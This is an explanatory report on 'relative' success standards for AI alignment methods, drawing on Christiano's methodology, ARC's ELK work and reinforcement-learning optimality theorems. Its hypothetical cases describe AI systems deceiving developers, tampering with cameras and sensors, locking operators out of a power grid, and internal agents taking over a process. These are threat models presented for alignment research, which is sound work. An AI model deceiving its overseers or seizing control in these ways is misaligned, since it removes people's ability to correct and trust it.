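# Relative success standards for AI alignment methods: requiring a method to work whenever any method could

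## From absolute guarantees to a relative standard

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them want. An *alignment method* is a procedure for producing such a system. It can be a way of gathering training data, a training objective, a check to run before release, or a combination of these. Alignment theorists mostly design methods for systems more capable than the ones they can test, and they do not know how those systems will reason, so much of their work involves describing possible situations and asking whether a method would work in them.

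Such a situation is a *case*. A full or partial description of a case covers how the AI thinks, what its human overseers know, and what the world around them is like. A method either succeeds or fails in each case. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the cases he works on in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. He writes a few lines of pseudocode that a neural network might execute. He adds a simple world in which that program performs well, and an assumption about gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its error) under which training would produce that program. If the resulting AI tries to kill everyone despite the method, the method has failed in that case.

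An *absolute guarantee* is the claim that one method succeeds in every case under consideration. Such a guarantee would be useful because nobody knows which case will turn out to be the real one. But a broad enough list of cases will include some in which no method works. For example, every possible alignment method fails if the operators discard what it produces and run a different system instead.

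Pointing to such a case is a *universal objection*: an objection that, if sound, defeats every alignment method and so cannot rank one above another. A lock is not a bad lock because a meteorite could hit the house. The remark about the meteorite is true, but it applies to the cheapest padlock and the best deadbolt alike, and a person choosing between them learns nothing from it. (It might still matter to someone deciding whether to buy insurance.)

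*Alignment UKAISI 2025* (2025), a set of slides, lists "no-gos" for the field. Two of these are that aligning an AI to all human values will not work, and that reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the intended task, is inevitable for limited agents in large environments. If these results hold for every method, they are no reason to prefer one proposal over another. They may be an excellent reason to change the goal, and the slides recommend working with small sets of values and concentrating on the parts of the environment that matter most.

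Suppose that only three cases matter. Method A succeeds in cases 1 and 2, method B succeeds only in case 1, and no method anyone could build succeeds in case 3. Neither A nor B offers an absolute guarantee, so requiring one doesn't distinguish A from B, or either of them from a method that fails in all three cases.

Repairing the test by counting failures would make the score arbitrary, because there is no natural way to divide possible situations into cases. Splitting case 2 into ten variants would change the score. Weighting each failure by its probability would be better, but nobody has trustworthy probabilities for how future AI systems will think. The *relative standard* avoids both problems by requiring a method to succeed in every case where some method could. Method A meets this standard, but Method B does not, because A's success in case 2 shows that B's failure there was avoidable.

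Case 3 is an *unsolvable case*, one in which no method in the *comparison class* succeeds. The comparison class is the set of methods that "some method" ranges over, together with the computing budget and the information they may use. An *excused case* is one in which a judge does not hold failure against a method, on the claim that the case is unsolvable. A case can be unsolvable without being excused, or excused without being unsolvable, because unsolvability depends on the case and the comparison class, while the judge decides whether to excuse it and may decide wrongly or in their own favor.

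### What Christiano asked for in 2021

The clearest root of the relative standard is the essay *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), which starts from one narrow kind of failure. Christiano calls an AI *egregiously misaligned* if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. The term does not cover clumsiness or an honest misreading of what a user wanted. He observed that most techniques for preventing egregious misalignment depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalize and how they change as they grow. He wanted a technique that would work whatever those facts turned out to be. His goal was to find competitive machine-learning algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how they lead to egregious misalignment.

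The word "competitive" in that sentence rules out the trivial solution of building nothing powerful. Christiano starts from an *unaligned benchmark*, the AI system one would build without regard to alignment, and calls a method competitive if its product costs only slightly more than the benchmark for the same ability. He rejects the trivial solution for economic reasons. In the AXRP interview he imagined an algorithm whose outputs are valuable to a company and also likely to lead to disaster, where the owner understands neither why they are valuable nor why they are dangerous. An owner who declines to use the outputs gives up profit that competitors can take, and the people willing to take the risk end up controlling what happens. So a story in which a method turns out far too expensive counts against it just as a story of deception does.

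The first worked example in *My research methodology* shows how little it takes to reject a method. An AI predicts what its cameras will show after each plan it might carry out. Humans rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for the plan whose video rates highest. Christiano then tells the failure story:

- The predictive model understands the world better than the human raters do.
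- Some plans acquire influence in ways that are obvious to the model and invisible to the humans.
- That influence is enough to tamper with the cameras and stage a convincing fiction.
- The fiction looks better than any real future on offer, so the search selects the plan that produces it.

Christiano did not claim to know whether or when this would happen, though he thought it pretty likely eventually. The story was consistent with everything he knew about the world, which was enough for him to conclude that human feedback cannot handle the worst plausible situation and to look for another approach.

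This is a worst-case standard. It disregards a method's average performance, and the story only has to be plausible, not likely. Christiano thought such a high bar might make the research easier in some ways. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than working out how it behaves in practice, and a theorist who demands success everywhere can work on extreme toy examples. Later that year, ARC gave another reason in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which addresses the problem of training an AI to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. ARC feared that a method adequate for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another.

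Even so, a method that passed Christiano's test would not come with an absolute guarantee of safety. He did not expect a proof. At best, he wrote, there would be convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible story about how the method could fail. A cleverer critic could still find one later. He also expected much practical work to remain after the theory was done, including measuring how much more the aligned system costs.

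*My research methodology* describes two outcomes that would count as success. The first is a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story, and the next step is to build it and see how it works. The second is a general account of why alignment could be impossible, which Christiano tries to draw from the failure stories when they have accumulated against particular algorithms and no new algorithm is in sight. He calls this a second kind of "victory condition" and hopes it would reveal the fundamental difficulties, for instance by identifying the extra assumptions about the world that any working approach would need.

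Christiano and colleagues restated the two outcomes for their narrower problem as either a solution that appears to work on paper, or a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and undermines the intuition that a solution ought to exist. The second outcome doesn't prove that a case is unsolvable, because a small group of researchers could fail to think of an algorithm that solves it.

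### A clause left mostly unspoken

Read literally, Christiano's 2021 goal is absolute. Any plausible failure story eliminates a method, whether or not another method would have done better in the same case. Christiano considered the objection that any algorithm will surely be egregiously misaligned under *some* conditions. A defender of the relative standard could reply that conditions under which nothing could work do not count. Christiano instead replied that there was a fair chance that some algorithm is never egregiously misaligned, and that the odds were good enough to justify the gamble. He thought so partly because, in his experience, problems in theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there is none.

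The relative clause comes in through the way he handles cases once his algorithms start to look doomed. At that point he returns to the failure stories and fills in details, and some stories fall apart. One of them concerned an AI that predicts everything by simulating the world atom by atom. On inspection this was impossible, because the computer running the simulation would itself have to be part of what it simulates in full detail. Throwing out an incoherent story excuses nothing, since the situation it describes could not arise. (In this instance the relief was temporary. Christiano replaced the atoms with a model that was merely alien to humans, and the same difficulty came back.)

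Christiano's second move is closer to an excuse. He may add an assumption about the world that he thinks "makes alignment possible", and drop every story that violates it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that humans with aligned AI can copy whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence. A story that violates this assumption may be coherent, but he can drop it partly because alignment looks hopeless if the story is true. The relative standard permits very nearly the same thing. Christiano does use the word "excuses" in the essay, but there he is asking for precision about why a story being unrealistic should excuse egregious misalignment. That is a different reason from no method being able to cope.

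The clause is implicit elsewhere too. In the AXRP interview, the step after telling a story that ends in doom is to ask what one would want to happen in that case, and what gradient descent should have learned instead. The question makes sense only if a better outcome was available. ARC's research game, in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a case where it fails, includes a similar step. When Christiano and colleagues defend a deliberately simple test case against the objection that it is unrealistic, they argue partly that nothing in it seems to force an honest system to lie or fail, and they could describe what an honest system would do there.

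The nearest thing to an explicit statement comes from alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, separates several reasons for assuming the worst and illustrates one of them with cryptography. The inventors of public-key cryptography made the simple, pessimistic assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they did not believe that someone was always listening. A scheme that worked under this assumption would also work in every milder situation, while a failure to find one would show that people had to keep eavesdroppers out by other means. Shlegeris recommends that alignment researchers who make worst-case assumptions for this reason answer their critics by granting that the situation is surprisingly bad, and saying that they will keep trying to solve it because nobody has yet convinced them that their assumptions make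 the problem impossible. It follows that if somebody did convince them, they would have reason to relax the assumptions.

This standard can be summarized as "succeed unless no algorithm could succeed." That wording does not appear in *My research methodology*, so it is safest to treat it as an interpretation of the methodology rather than a quotation. Under Christiano's stated goal, one plausible story of how a method fails is enough to reject it, while applying the slogan also requires a reason to think that another method would have succeeded.

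Stating the clause explicitly also raises problems that the 2021 wording could avoid. The standard may not be coherent, since different methods might handle different cases with no single method able to handle them all. "Some method could" also has no definite meaning until someone specifies the comparison class of methods. Finally, it is unclear how to show that a case is unsolvable, because failing to think of a solution is weak evidence that none exists.

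The relative standard excuses a method for failing in cases that no method could solve, but those cases can still happen. Christiano told AXRP that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long skeptical of mainstream approaches, were very pessimistic about aligning anything that resembles contemporary deep learning. If they are right, and the comparison class contains only methods for aligning such systems, then nearly every case that matters is unsolvable, and a method could meet the standard while protecting almost nobody.

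## Stating the standard so that a method can meet it

Let S(a, w) mean that method *a* succeeds in case *w*. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", each standard fits on one line:

- Absolute guarantee: ∃a ∀w S(a, w). There is a method *a* such that, for every case *w*, *a* succeeds in *w*.
- Relative standard: ∃a ∀w [ (∃b S(b, w)) → S(a, w) ]. There is a method *a* such that, for every case *w*, if some method *b* succeeds in *w*, then *a* succeeds in *w*.

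The relative standard quantifies over *a* first, then *w*, then *b*, so the candidate method *a* must stay the same across cases while the comparison method *b* can change. An athlete under this rule would have to match the best sprinter in the 100 meters and the best thrower in the javelin.

Methods A and B gave no trouble earlier because A succeeded wherever B did. Nothing in the definition ensures that one method succeeds wherever any other does. (The calculations with "left" and "right" below are derivations from these definitions, not published results.)

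### Two cases that look alike

Suppose a developer has trained two AI systems, one on the left and one on the right, and has to put one of them in charge of a power grid. One system is honest. The other will lock its operators out as soon as it has control, and nobody will be able to take control back. Every available test gives the same results for both. In case 1 the honest system is on the left, and in case 2 it is on the right.

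| Method | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | succeeds | fails |
| Always right | fails | succeeds |

Putting neither system in charge would be safe but not competitive, so it fails in both cases.

Both cases are solvable, so the relative standard, taken literally, requires a method to succeed in both. But a method that receives the same evidence in both cases makes the same choice in both, and that choice is wrong in one of them. No method can meet the standard, which makes it as useless here as an absolute guarantee. The problem is that a case counts as solvable even if a method succeeds in it only by luck. "Always left" makes case 1 solvable in this way, without any information about which system is honest.

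Theorists of reinforcement learning know this problem well. They study an *agent* that acts, observes the results and receives numerical rewards. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from the history so far, and the *environment* determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets. Policies correspond to methods here, and environments to cases. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter describes two environments in which the agent's first action, 0 or 1, determines all its rewards. In one, action 0 leads to heaven (a reward of 1 at every step) and action 1 leads to hell (a reward of 0 at every step). In the other, the outcomes are reversed. An agent that knows its environment collects *m* units of reward over *m* steps, while an agent that must choose its first action without knowing collects nothing in one of the two.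 Hutter concludes that "No single agent can perform well in both environments".

Another method, "look", runs a new test that distinguishes the honest system from the treacherous one, then picks the honest one. It succeeds in both cases, so it meets the relative standard. Both cases were solvable before, but the new test changes the verdict on "always left". Previously, any method that succeeded in case 1 had to fail in case 2, but now a better method can avoid that failure. The test only helps if the developer runs it before handing over the grid, and if it takes few enough resources for the method to stay competitive.

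If the developer could undo a wrong choice, they could learn about a system by trying it. In Hutter's second example, an agent can give any of *N* answers and only one earns a reward. An agent that works through the list makes at most *N* − 1 mistakes and is right from then on. With a thousand possible answers it might be wrong 999 times, but each mistake loses it only one step's reward, whereas a single mistake in the heaven-and-hell pair loses it all the reward.

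### Excusing groups of cases

One fix is to judge cases in groups. Two cases belong to the same group if no method in the comparison class can tell them apart before it has to make an irreversible choice. The judge excuses a group if no single method succeeds in every case in it. Without the new test, cases 1 and 2 form a group, and the judge excuses it, so both "always left" and "always right" pass.

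This rule excuses too much. Suppose a group contains only case 1 and a case 3 in which both systems are treacherous and the tests don't reveal it. "Always left" is the better method, because it saves the grid in case 1 and nothing saves it in case 3. But no method succeeds in both cases, so the judge has to excuse every failure in the group, including that of "always right" in case 1. The same argument could be used to defend other bad methods, since almost any ordinary case has an unsolvable counterpart that looks the same until it is too late. The judge therefore has to remove the unsolvable cases before forming the groups.

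Hutter proved a theorem of the same form, on a much larger scale, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. It concerns a policy that gives each environment in a class a prior weight and maximizes the weighted average of its expected rewards. If there are policies whose average reward per step approaches the best possible in every environment of the class as the agent's lifespan grows, then the weighted policy's average reward does too.

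Over a finite lifespan, the weighted policy can lose a lot of reward. If some policy comes within Δ of the best total reward in every environment, the weighted policy comes within Δ/*w*, where *w* is the prior weight of the true environment. A weight of one in a thousand therefore allows a shortfall of 1000Δ.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* recommends theorems of this kind in terms very close to the relative standard. Hutter writes that the key is to prove "relative results", and that his agent "cannot be blamed for failing" at tasks that no policy can solve. But the theorem's condition covers the whole class of environments at once, so it has the same fault as the group rule, with the entire class as one group. If the class includes the heaven-and-hell pair, no policy satisfies the condition, and the theorem guarantees nothing about any environment in the class, however easy.

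Hutter's worked example is the class of *ergodic Markov decision processes*, which contains no such pairs. In these environments the next observation depends only on the last observation and the last action, and some policy visits every state again and again, so an agent can always recover from a mistake. Some policies for this class have an average shortfall per step of at most a constant times m^(−1/3), where *m* is the lifespan.

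The group rule is still flawed after unsolvable cases are removed. No single method handles both case 1 and case 2, so the judge excuses everyone in that group, even a developer who puts neither system in charge and fails in both cases.

### Asking only that no other method be better across the board

A different repair rules out that developer's method. It requires only that no other method *dominate* the candidate, a condition known as Pareto optimality. One method dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. "Always left" and "always right" both pass, because each succeeds where the other fails. Putting neither system in charge does not pass, because both of those methods dominate it. If "look" is available, it dominates all three. Case 3 doesn't affect these comparisons, because every method fails there.

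The condition becomes empty once the list of cases is broad enough. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all "lower semicomputable" environments, which are roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the result for any class that contains the computable environments. The proof is by contradiction:

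1. Suppose that policy *q* dominates policy *p*.
2. Then at some point *p* and *q* choose different actions after the same history, and *q* does better from there in some environment. Take the first such history.
3. Construct an environment that reproduces this history, and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one *p* chooses, and 0 forever otherwise.
4. In this environment *p* earns more than *q*, so *q* does not dominate *p* after all.

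Leike and Hutter call such constructions "buddy environments". This one is computable even if *p* is not, because it needs only one finite history and one action. It also has finitely many states, so the condition is empty for much smaller classes too.

Hutter had earlier proved Pareto optimality for AIXI, his idealized agent, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The 2015 theorem made that result much less interesting, because an agent that repeats one action forever is also Pareto optimal.

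The same trick works for alignment methods, though Leike and Hutter don't discuss them. For any bad method, someone can describe a world in which a hidden power sabotages every project that uses a different method. As long as that world is on the list of cases, no other method dominates the bad one. Asking for an undominated method is therefore useful only if the list is limited. Christiano's requirement that a failure story be plausible is one way to limit it.

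### Probabilities and regret

The judge could also score each method by its probability of success instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose the developer gives case 1 a probability of 0.9 and case 2 a probability of 0.1. "Always left" then succeeds with probability 0.9 and "always right" with probability 0.1. Flipping a fair coin succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so a developer who cannot look to see which case holds should choose left.

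*Regret* is the gap between what a method achieves in a case and what the best method for that case would have achieved. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the regrets are:

| Method | Case 1 | Case 2 | Expected regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Look | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A method incurs no regret for failing a case that no method could solve. In case 3, even the best method scores 0, so every method has a regret of 0. With scores of 0 and 1, a method meets the literal relative standard exactly when its regret is 0 in every case. A *regret bound* relaxes this by allowing some positive regret.

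Without a way to look, no method can get its worst regret below 0.5. A method that picks left with probability *q* has a regret of 1 − *q* in case 1 and *q* in case 2, and the larger of these is smallest when *q* is 0.5, which is a coin flip. A judge who considers only worst regret therefore prefers the coin flip to "always left", even if case 1 is nine times as likely as case 2. The coin flip still loses the grid half the time, and most people would not call that safe.

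The two measures also rank imperfect tests differently. A test that identifies the honest system 85% of the time in either case has an expected regret of 0.15, which is worse than the 0.1 of "always left". But its worst regret is also 0.15, compared with 1 for "always left".

The choice that minimizes expected regret depends on the probabilities the developer assigns. If the developer swaps the 0.9 and the 0.1, "always right" becomes the best choice. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior*, a set of prior weights that favors an environment where the first departure from the policy leads to hell. An agent that maximizes expected reward under this prior follows the policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. While it does, it never collects the evidence that would show the prior to be wrong. Leike and Hutter apply this construction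 to a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments. They show that even "do nothing" can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score under a suitable prior.

### Counting only what the agent can still achieve

An agent trapped in "hell", where no action earns any reward, is doing as well as any agent could from there. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies two standards that compare a policy with the best that could be done from its current position. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, in every one of them, the gap between the best achievable future reward and the policy's future reward shrinks to zero over time. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero, which allows mistakes to continue forever as long as they become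 increasingly rare.

Both definitions measure the best achievable reward from the history the agent itself has produced. Every policy therefore qualifies in the heaven-and-hell pair, because nothing the agent does after the first step makes any difference. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent counts as optimal even if it deliberately enters a hell it cannot escape.

Even so, agents often cannot meet these standards. Lattimore and Hutter consider the class of all deterministic computable environments, with any computable discount function (the weights that determine how much later rewards count). They prove that:

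- No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
- No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.
- If the discount weight at step *k* is 1/(k(k+1)), no policy of any kind is weakly asymptotically optimal.

The proof of the first result again uses two environments that look alike. In one, the action "up" always earns 1/2 and "down" always earns 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches. The other environment is identical, except that a long enough stretch of "down" after that time unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never completes such a stretch, so it sees exactly the same rewards in both environments. Its future reward in the second stays at 1/2 or less, when at least 3/4 was available. (An impossibility theorem about eliciting latent knowledge relies on the same device.)

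A policy in these theorems is a fixed function from the history to the next action, and an agent that randomizes can do better. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that achieves strong asymptotic optimality as long as its planning horizon stays bounded. Inq explores at random, with a probability that falls as it has less left to learn. It is not computable, and the paper says that its guarantee means little by itself, because an agent that destroys itself on the first step and earns 0 thereafter is also asymptotically optimal.

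Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that the guarantee is dangerous as well as weak. Their No Heaven Assumption is that the true environment never lets the agent's expected future reward approach the maximum. Under this assumption, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent and any event, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible when the agent has no recognizable opportunity that keeps recurring to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, the event either happens or is no longer regularly accessible.

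If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it could no longer destroy itself.

Their proof uses another lookalike. Suppose the agent stops trying some sequence of actions in a situation that keeps coming up. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in it one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that must do well in every computable environment cannot ignore this possibility, so it keeps trying. If each try has at least probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *n* separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, the agent has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000 tries.

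An agent that weighs environments by probability can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 1/2. The other earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a probability of one half to that time never coming. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and earns 0, another try is worth at most about 0.455, and the agent should stop trying it. The agent may then miss the higher reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given what the alternative leads to.

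A judge of alignment methods has to decide whether a case was solvable before the method made its first irreversible choice. If the judge instead asks what could still succeed once the treacherous system controls the power grid, the answer is nothing, and the judge excuses the method that put the system in control. The same mistake is built into asymptotic optimality, though applying that point to alignment methods is also a derivation and not a claim from these papers.

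### Letting the agent ask

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) keeps the more demanding comparison with the best policy from the start, and gives the agent a way to check for traps. Kosoy defines a *trap* as a state that, once reached, forces the agent's total regret to grow at least in proportion to time. If two environments differ only in which of two actions leads into the trap, every algorithm has such regret in at least one of them.

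Kosoy observes that theorists usually avoid the problem either by assuming that the environment has no traps or by dividing time into episodes and treating the damage from earlier episodes as given. Algorithms that succeed by the episodic measure in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Kosoy's agent can hand a decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must take the best long-run action with at least some minimum probability. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It acts on its own only if the advisor might have taken the same action under every hypothesis the agent has not discarded.

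Under these conditions, regret per step goes to zero as the planning horizon grows. If the horizon becomes 16 times as long, Kosoy's bound on total regret becomes 8 times as large, and the number of delegations only about doubles. (These figures follow from exponents of 3/4 and 1/4 in the bounds.)

In the power-grid example, an advisor who knows which system is honest can resolve the problem with one answer. An advisor who has only the developer's information would not satisfy Kosoy's condition in both cases, and asking them would not help. Under Kosoy's theorem, the difficulty is therefore finding an advisor who can already tell the cases apart.

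Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent that asks for help, but they hold it to a lower standard. The agent, Mentee, lets a mentor explore for it. They prove that Mentee's performance at least matches the mentor's in the long run, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. The mentor can be far from optimal. In this report's terms, Mentee meets a relative standard whose comparison class contains only the mentor.

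### A version that a method can meet

A workable standard compares methods group by group. The judge starts with a stated comparison class and a limited list of plausible cases, and describes each case as it stands before the method's first irreversible choice. The judge then removes every case in which no method in the class succeeds. Two of the remaining cases belong to the same group if no method in the class can tell them apart before it has to make an irreversible choice. With G for a group, the standard becomes:

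∃a ∀G [ (∃b ∀w∈G S(b, w)) → (∀w∈G S(a, w)) ]

There is a method *a* such that, for every group G, if some method *b* succeeds in every case in G, then *a* does too. In groups that no single method can handle, the standard also requires that no method in the comparison class dominate *a*. This formulation is derived from the results above, and neither Christiano nor the learning theorists have published it as a standard.

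Without the new test, cases 1 and 2 are in the same group. There, "always left" and "always right" both meet the standard, but putting neither system in charge does not. Adding the test puts each case in its own group, and of these methods only "look" then meets the standard. Including case 3 doesn't change any of these results.

If there are finitely many groups and methods, we can construct a method that passes. For each group, we choose a method that succeeds throughout it, or an undominated one if no method does. The combined method first finds out which group it is in, without doing anything irreversible, and then does what the method chosen for that group would do.

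This construction assumes that the combined method is in the comparison class. That may be false, because running every test takes time and money, and enough compute to run each method separately may not be enough to run the combination. The construction also assumes that tests sort cases cleanly. A test that is right 85% of the time only partly distinguishes case 1 from case 2, so the judge must specify how much regret is acceptable.

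When no single method can handle a whole group of cases, the judge excuses some of the failures, even though each case is solvable on its own. The excuse applies to the group, so no individual case should be recorded as unsolvable. The standard also gives no reason to protect the grid in case 1 rather than case 2. A developer who chooses "always left" gives up case 2, and should say so and state the probabilities behind the choice.

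## Choosing which methods count as "any method"

Case 3 of the power-grid example, in which both AI systems are treacherous, was unsolvable only because the list of methods was short. A developer with more computing power could discard both systems and train a third. A developer who could examine the systems' internal workings might find and remove the source of the treachery. Engineers with ten years to work might write the control software by hand. Keeping the grid under human control would also have been safe, but the example excluded that option as uncompetitive.

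"Nothing could have worked" therefore means "nothing in the comparison class could have worked". Adding a method to the class can make an unsolvable case solvable, but never the reverse. A small class leaves more cases unsolvable, and the standard excuses a method's failures in those cases, so anyone who wants a method to look good has a reason to prefer a small class. The author of a standard should settle on the class before anyone knows where the method fails.

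Choosing which methods count as "any method" means deciding how much computation and human help they may use, what information they can access, and whether declining to build the system counts as a method.

### The computing budget

ARC sets its limit on computation relative to the unaligned benchmark. Christiano and colleagues want a competitive solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and they measure how much computation it adds. Ideally, the added computation would grow more slowly than the benchmark's own. If it grew with the square root of the benchmark's computation, for example, an overhead of 10% would shrink to 1% by the time the benchmark used 100 times as much.

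Christiano expected that measuring this overhead would require experiments. He notes in *My research methodology* that it matters a great deal whether the aligned system needs 1.01 times the resources of the benchmark or 101 times.

The budget is tight because of economic pressure. As Christiano described on AXRP, a safe method doesn't help if it is so expensive that most developers won't use it.

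A budget also has to specify what it covers. In ARC's setting, one part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what will happen, and another, the reporter, answers questions about what the predictor knows. A commenter on ARC's contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, suggested rewarding the AI for thinking in concepts that humans recognize. Someone replied that this could make the AI much worse at predicting, because the best predictor might use concepts that make no sense to humans. Another commenter asked why the same objection didn't apply to every proposal, and was told that most proposals leave the predictor alone. If training the reporter takes 10% of the resources needed to train the predictor, doubling that only raises it to 20%, whereas interfering with the predictor risks making the whole system less capable.

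### Gradient descent and science

One strategy that Christiano and colleagues consider for ELK fails because of the budget. A powerful AI may exploit facts that no human knows. Humans can't label training examples that depend on those facts, so the AI never learns to report them honestly. The strategy is to have AI assistants speed up "doing science" first, so that people could label harder examples. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, including reading books and considering arguments as well as running experiments.

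Christiano and colleagues make generous assumptions about the assistants. They suppose that techniques such as debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge, produce assistants that do science well and describe the results as honestly as they can. The strategy still fails in the following case:

1. Gradient descent builds the AI's picture of the world by making whatever changes improve its predictions.
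2. Humans and their assistants improve the human picture only through changes that humans understand.
3. Nothing guarantees that these two processes acquire the same knowledge for the same amount of computation. In this case, gradient descent is far more efficient.
4. Assistants good enough to teach humans everything the AI knows would therefore cost much more to train than the AI itself.
5. Within the budget, some facts stay beyond human understanding. The AI can exploit them to tamper with its sensors, and the reporter doesn't mention it.

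Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second model could easily cost much more to train. They say someone might refute the counterexample by showing that groups of humans doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but they don't see how that argument would go.

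The failure depends on the limit on computation. ARC expected that humans could understand the missing facts given enough time or AI assistance, but not within that limit. If the comparison methods had no limit, one that teaches humans everything, however much computation that takes, might solve this case. The relative standard would then count failure here against every method that stays within the limit, even if the only successful method needs a thousand times the available computation. The comparison methods should therefore have the same limit as the method being judged.

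Even with the budget in place, the counterexample doesn't show that the case is unsolvable. It defeats only one family of strategies. Christiano and colleagues then considered another, called imitative generalization, in which a computer searches for the change to human beliefs that would most improve human predictions, using the computation that would have gone into training the benchmark. This strategy has a different problem, because the best picture of the world might not include familiar concepts such as "diamond", and humans then wouldn't know how to use it to answer questions. Two failed strategies don't come close to showing that every method within the budget fails, so a judge who excused the case on this evidence would be too lenient.

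### ELK without a budget

A reader of the prize announcement asked whether ARC considered "ELK-unlimited" (ELK without the competitiveness requirement) solved. The reader suspected it was still open. The question was natural because ARC's published objection to having AI help humans depended on the budget.

The reply guessed that the strategy "doesn't work anyway, at least not without a lot of work", though the counterexamples are less obvious and "get weirder". It gave three reasons:

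- The training data is still finite, and nobody has a scheme for collecting it. The trained system may pursue the wrong goal in situations that the data doesn't cover.
- Even an idealized hierarchy of humans, each able to pass questions on to others, might never work out all the science, however long it had.
- If the hierarchy did work well, agents with goals of their own would probably arise inside the process and take it over. The reply's author was not sure how to prevent this without competitiveness.

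The third reason suggests that lifting the budget can create a safety problem as well as remove an obstacle, because a slow, careful process has to keep control of whatever faster reasoning goes on inside it. The reply's author admitted that these counterexamples were "a bit of a mess".

Another reader asked for any strategy that ARC believed would solve ELK but reduce the AI's abilities unacceptably. The respondent said the answer depended on how much ability the developer wanted to keep. A developer who will settle for less can train the AI to predict what humans would predict, instead of what will happen, and use science and debate to improve the human predictions. For an AI with abilities well beyond human ones, the respondent knew of no solution whose only drawback was needing a very large amount of computation, and guessed that finding one would mostly solve the problem.

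ARC still emphasized the budget for two reasons. Doing science seems like it would work with enough computation, so the budget is the simplest way to explain why ARC rejects that approach. ARC also didn't expect a very slow solution to be much easier to find than a fast one, because most kinds of slowdown can become arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

An author who removes the budget therefore can't assume that every ELK case becomes solvable, and nobody knows which ones do. With a budget, it is still hard to settle which cases are solvable, but the arguments are at least about methods that someone could run.

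### Human time and help

Who does the work can matter more than how many hours it takes. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate an AI-run security system and try to fool another person who is watching. Suppose the system's camera has a hundred software flaws that a human could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around flaw 9. The observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. If the operator labels the example instead, the label is correct. The operator doesn't have to be cleverer than the observer, just as someone who encrypts a message knows what it says, while an equally clever person without the key could take impossibly long to find out.

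If the comparison class allows only observers to label data, some cases will look unsolvable even though a second person could solve them. Adding operators doesn't help when the AI exploits a fact that no human knows.

Human time has another role in ELK, which should be kept separate from the comparison class. Christiano and colleagues imagine giving people the AI's finished picture of the world, so that they only have to work out which parts correspond to familiar things. Discovering such a picture from scratch might take civilization tens of thousands of years, but recognizing the right correspondence might take only a few years. ARC doesn't expect to have time to run this procedure, but it wants to be convinced that a team with enough time could, because a description of how the team recognizes the right answer might supply a training objective.

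A slow procedure can define what counts as a correct answer without being a method in the comparison class. For example, a standard could define the correct answer as the one that a hundred experts would agree on after five years of study, even if nobody could reach that answer in the six months before release. It is sensible to limit the comparison class to methods that need no more people, expertise or time than the developer could actually assign to the work.

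### Behavior or internals

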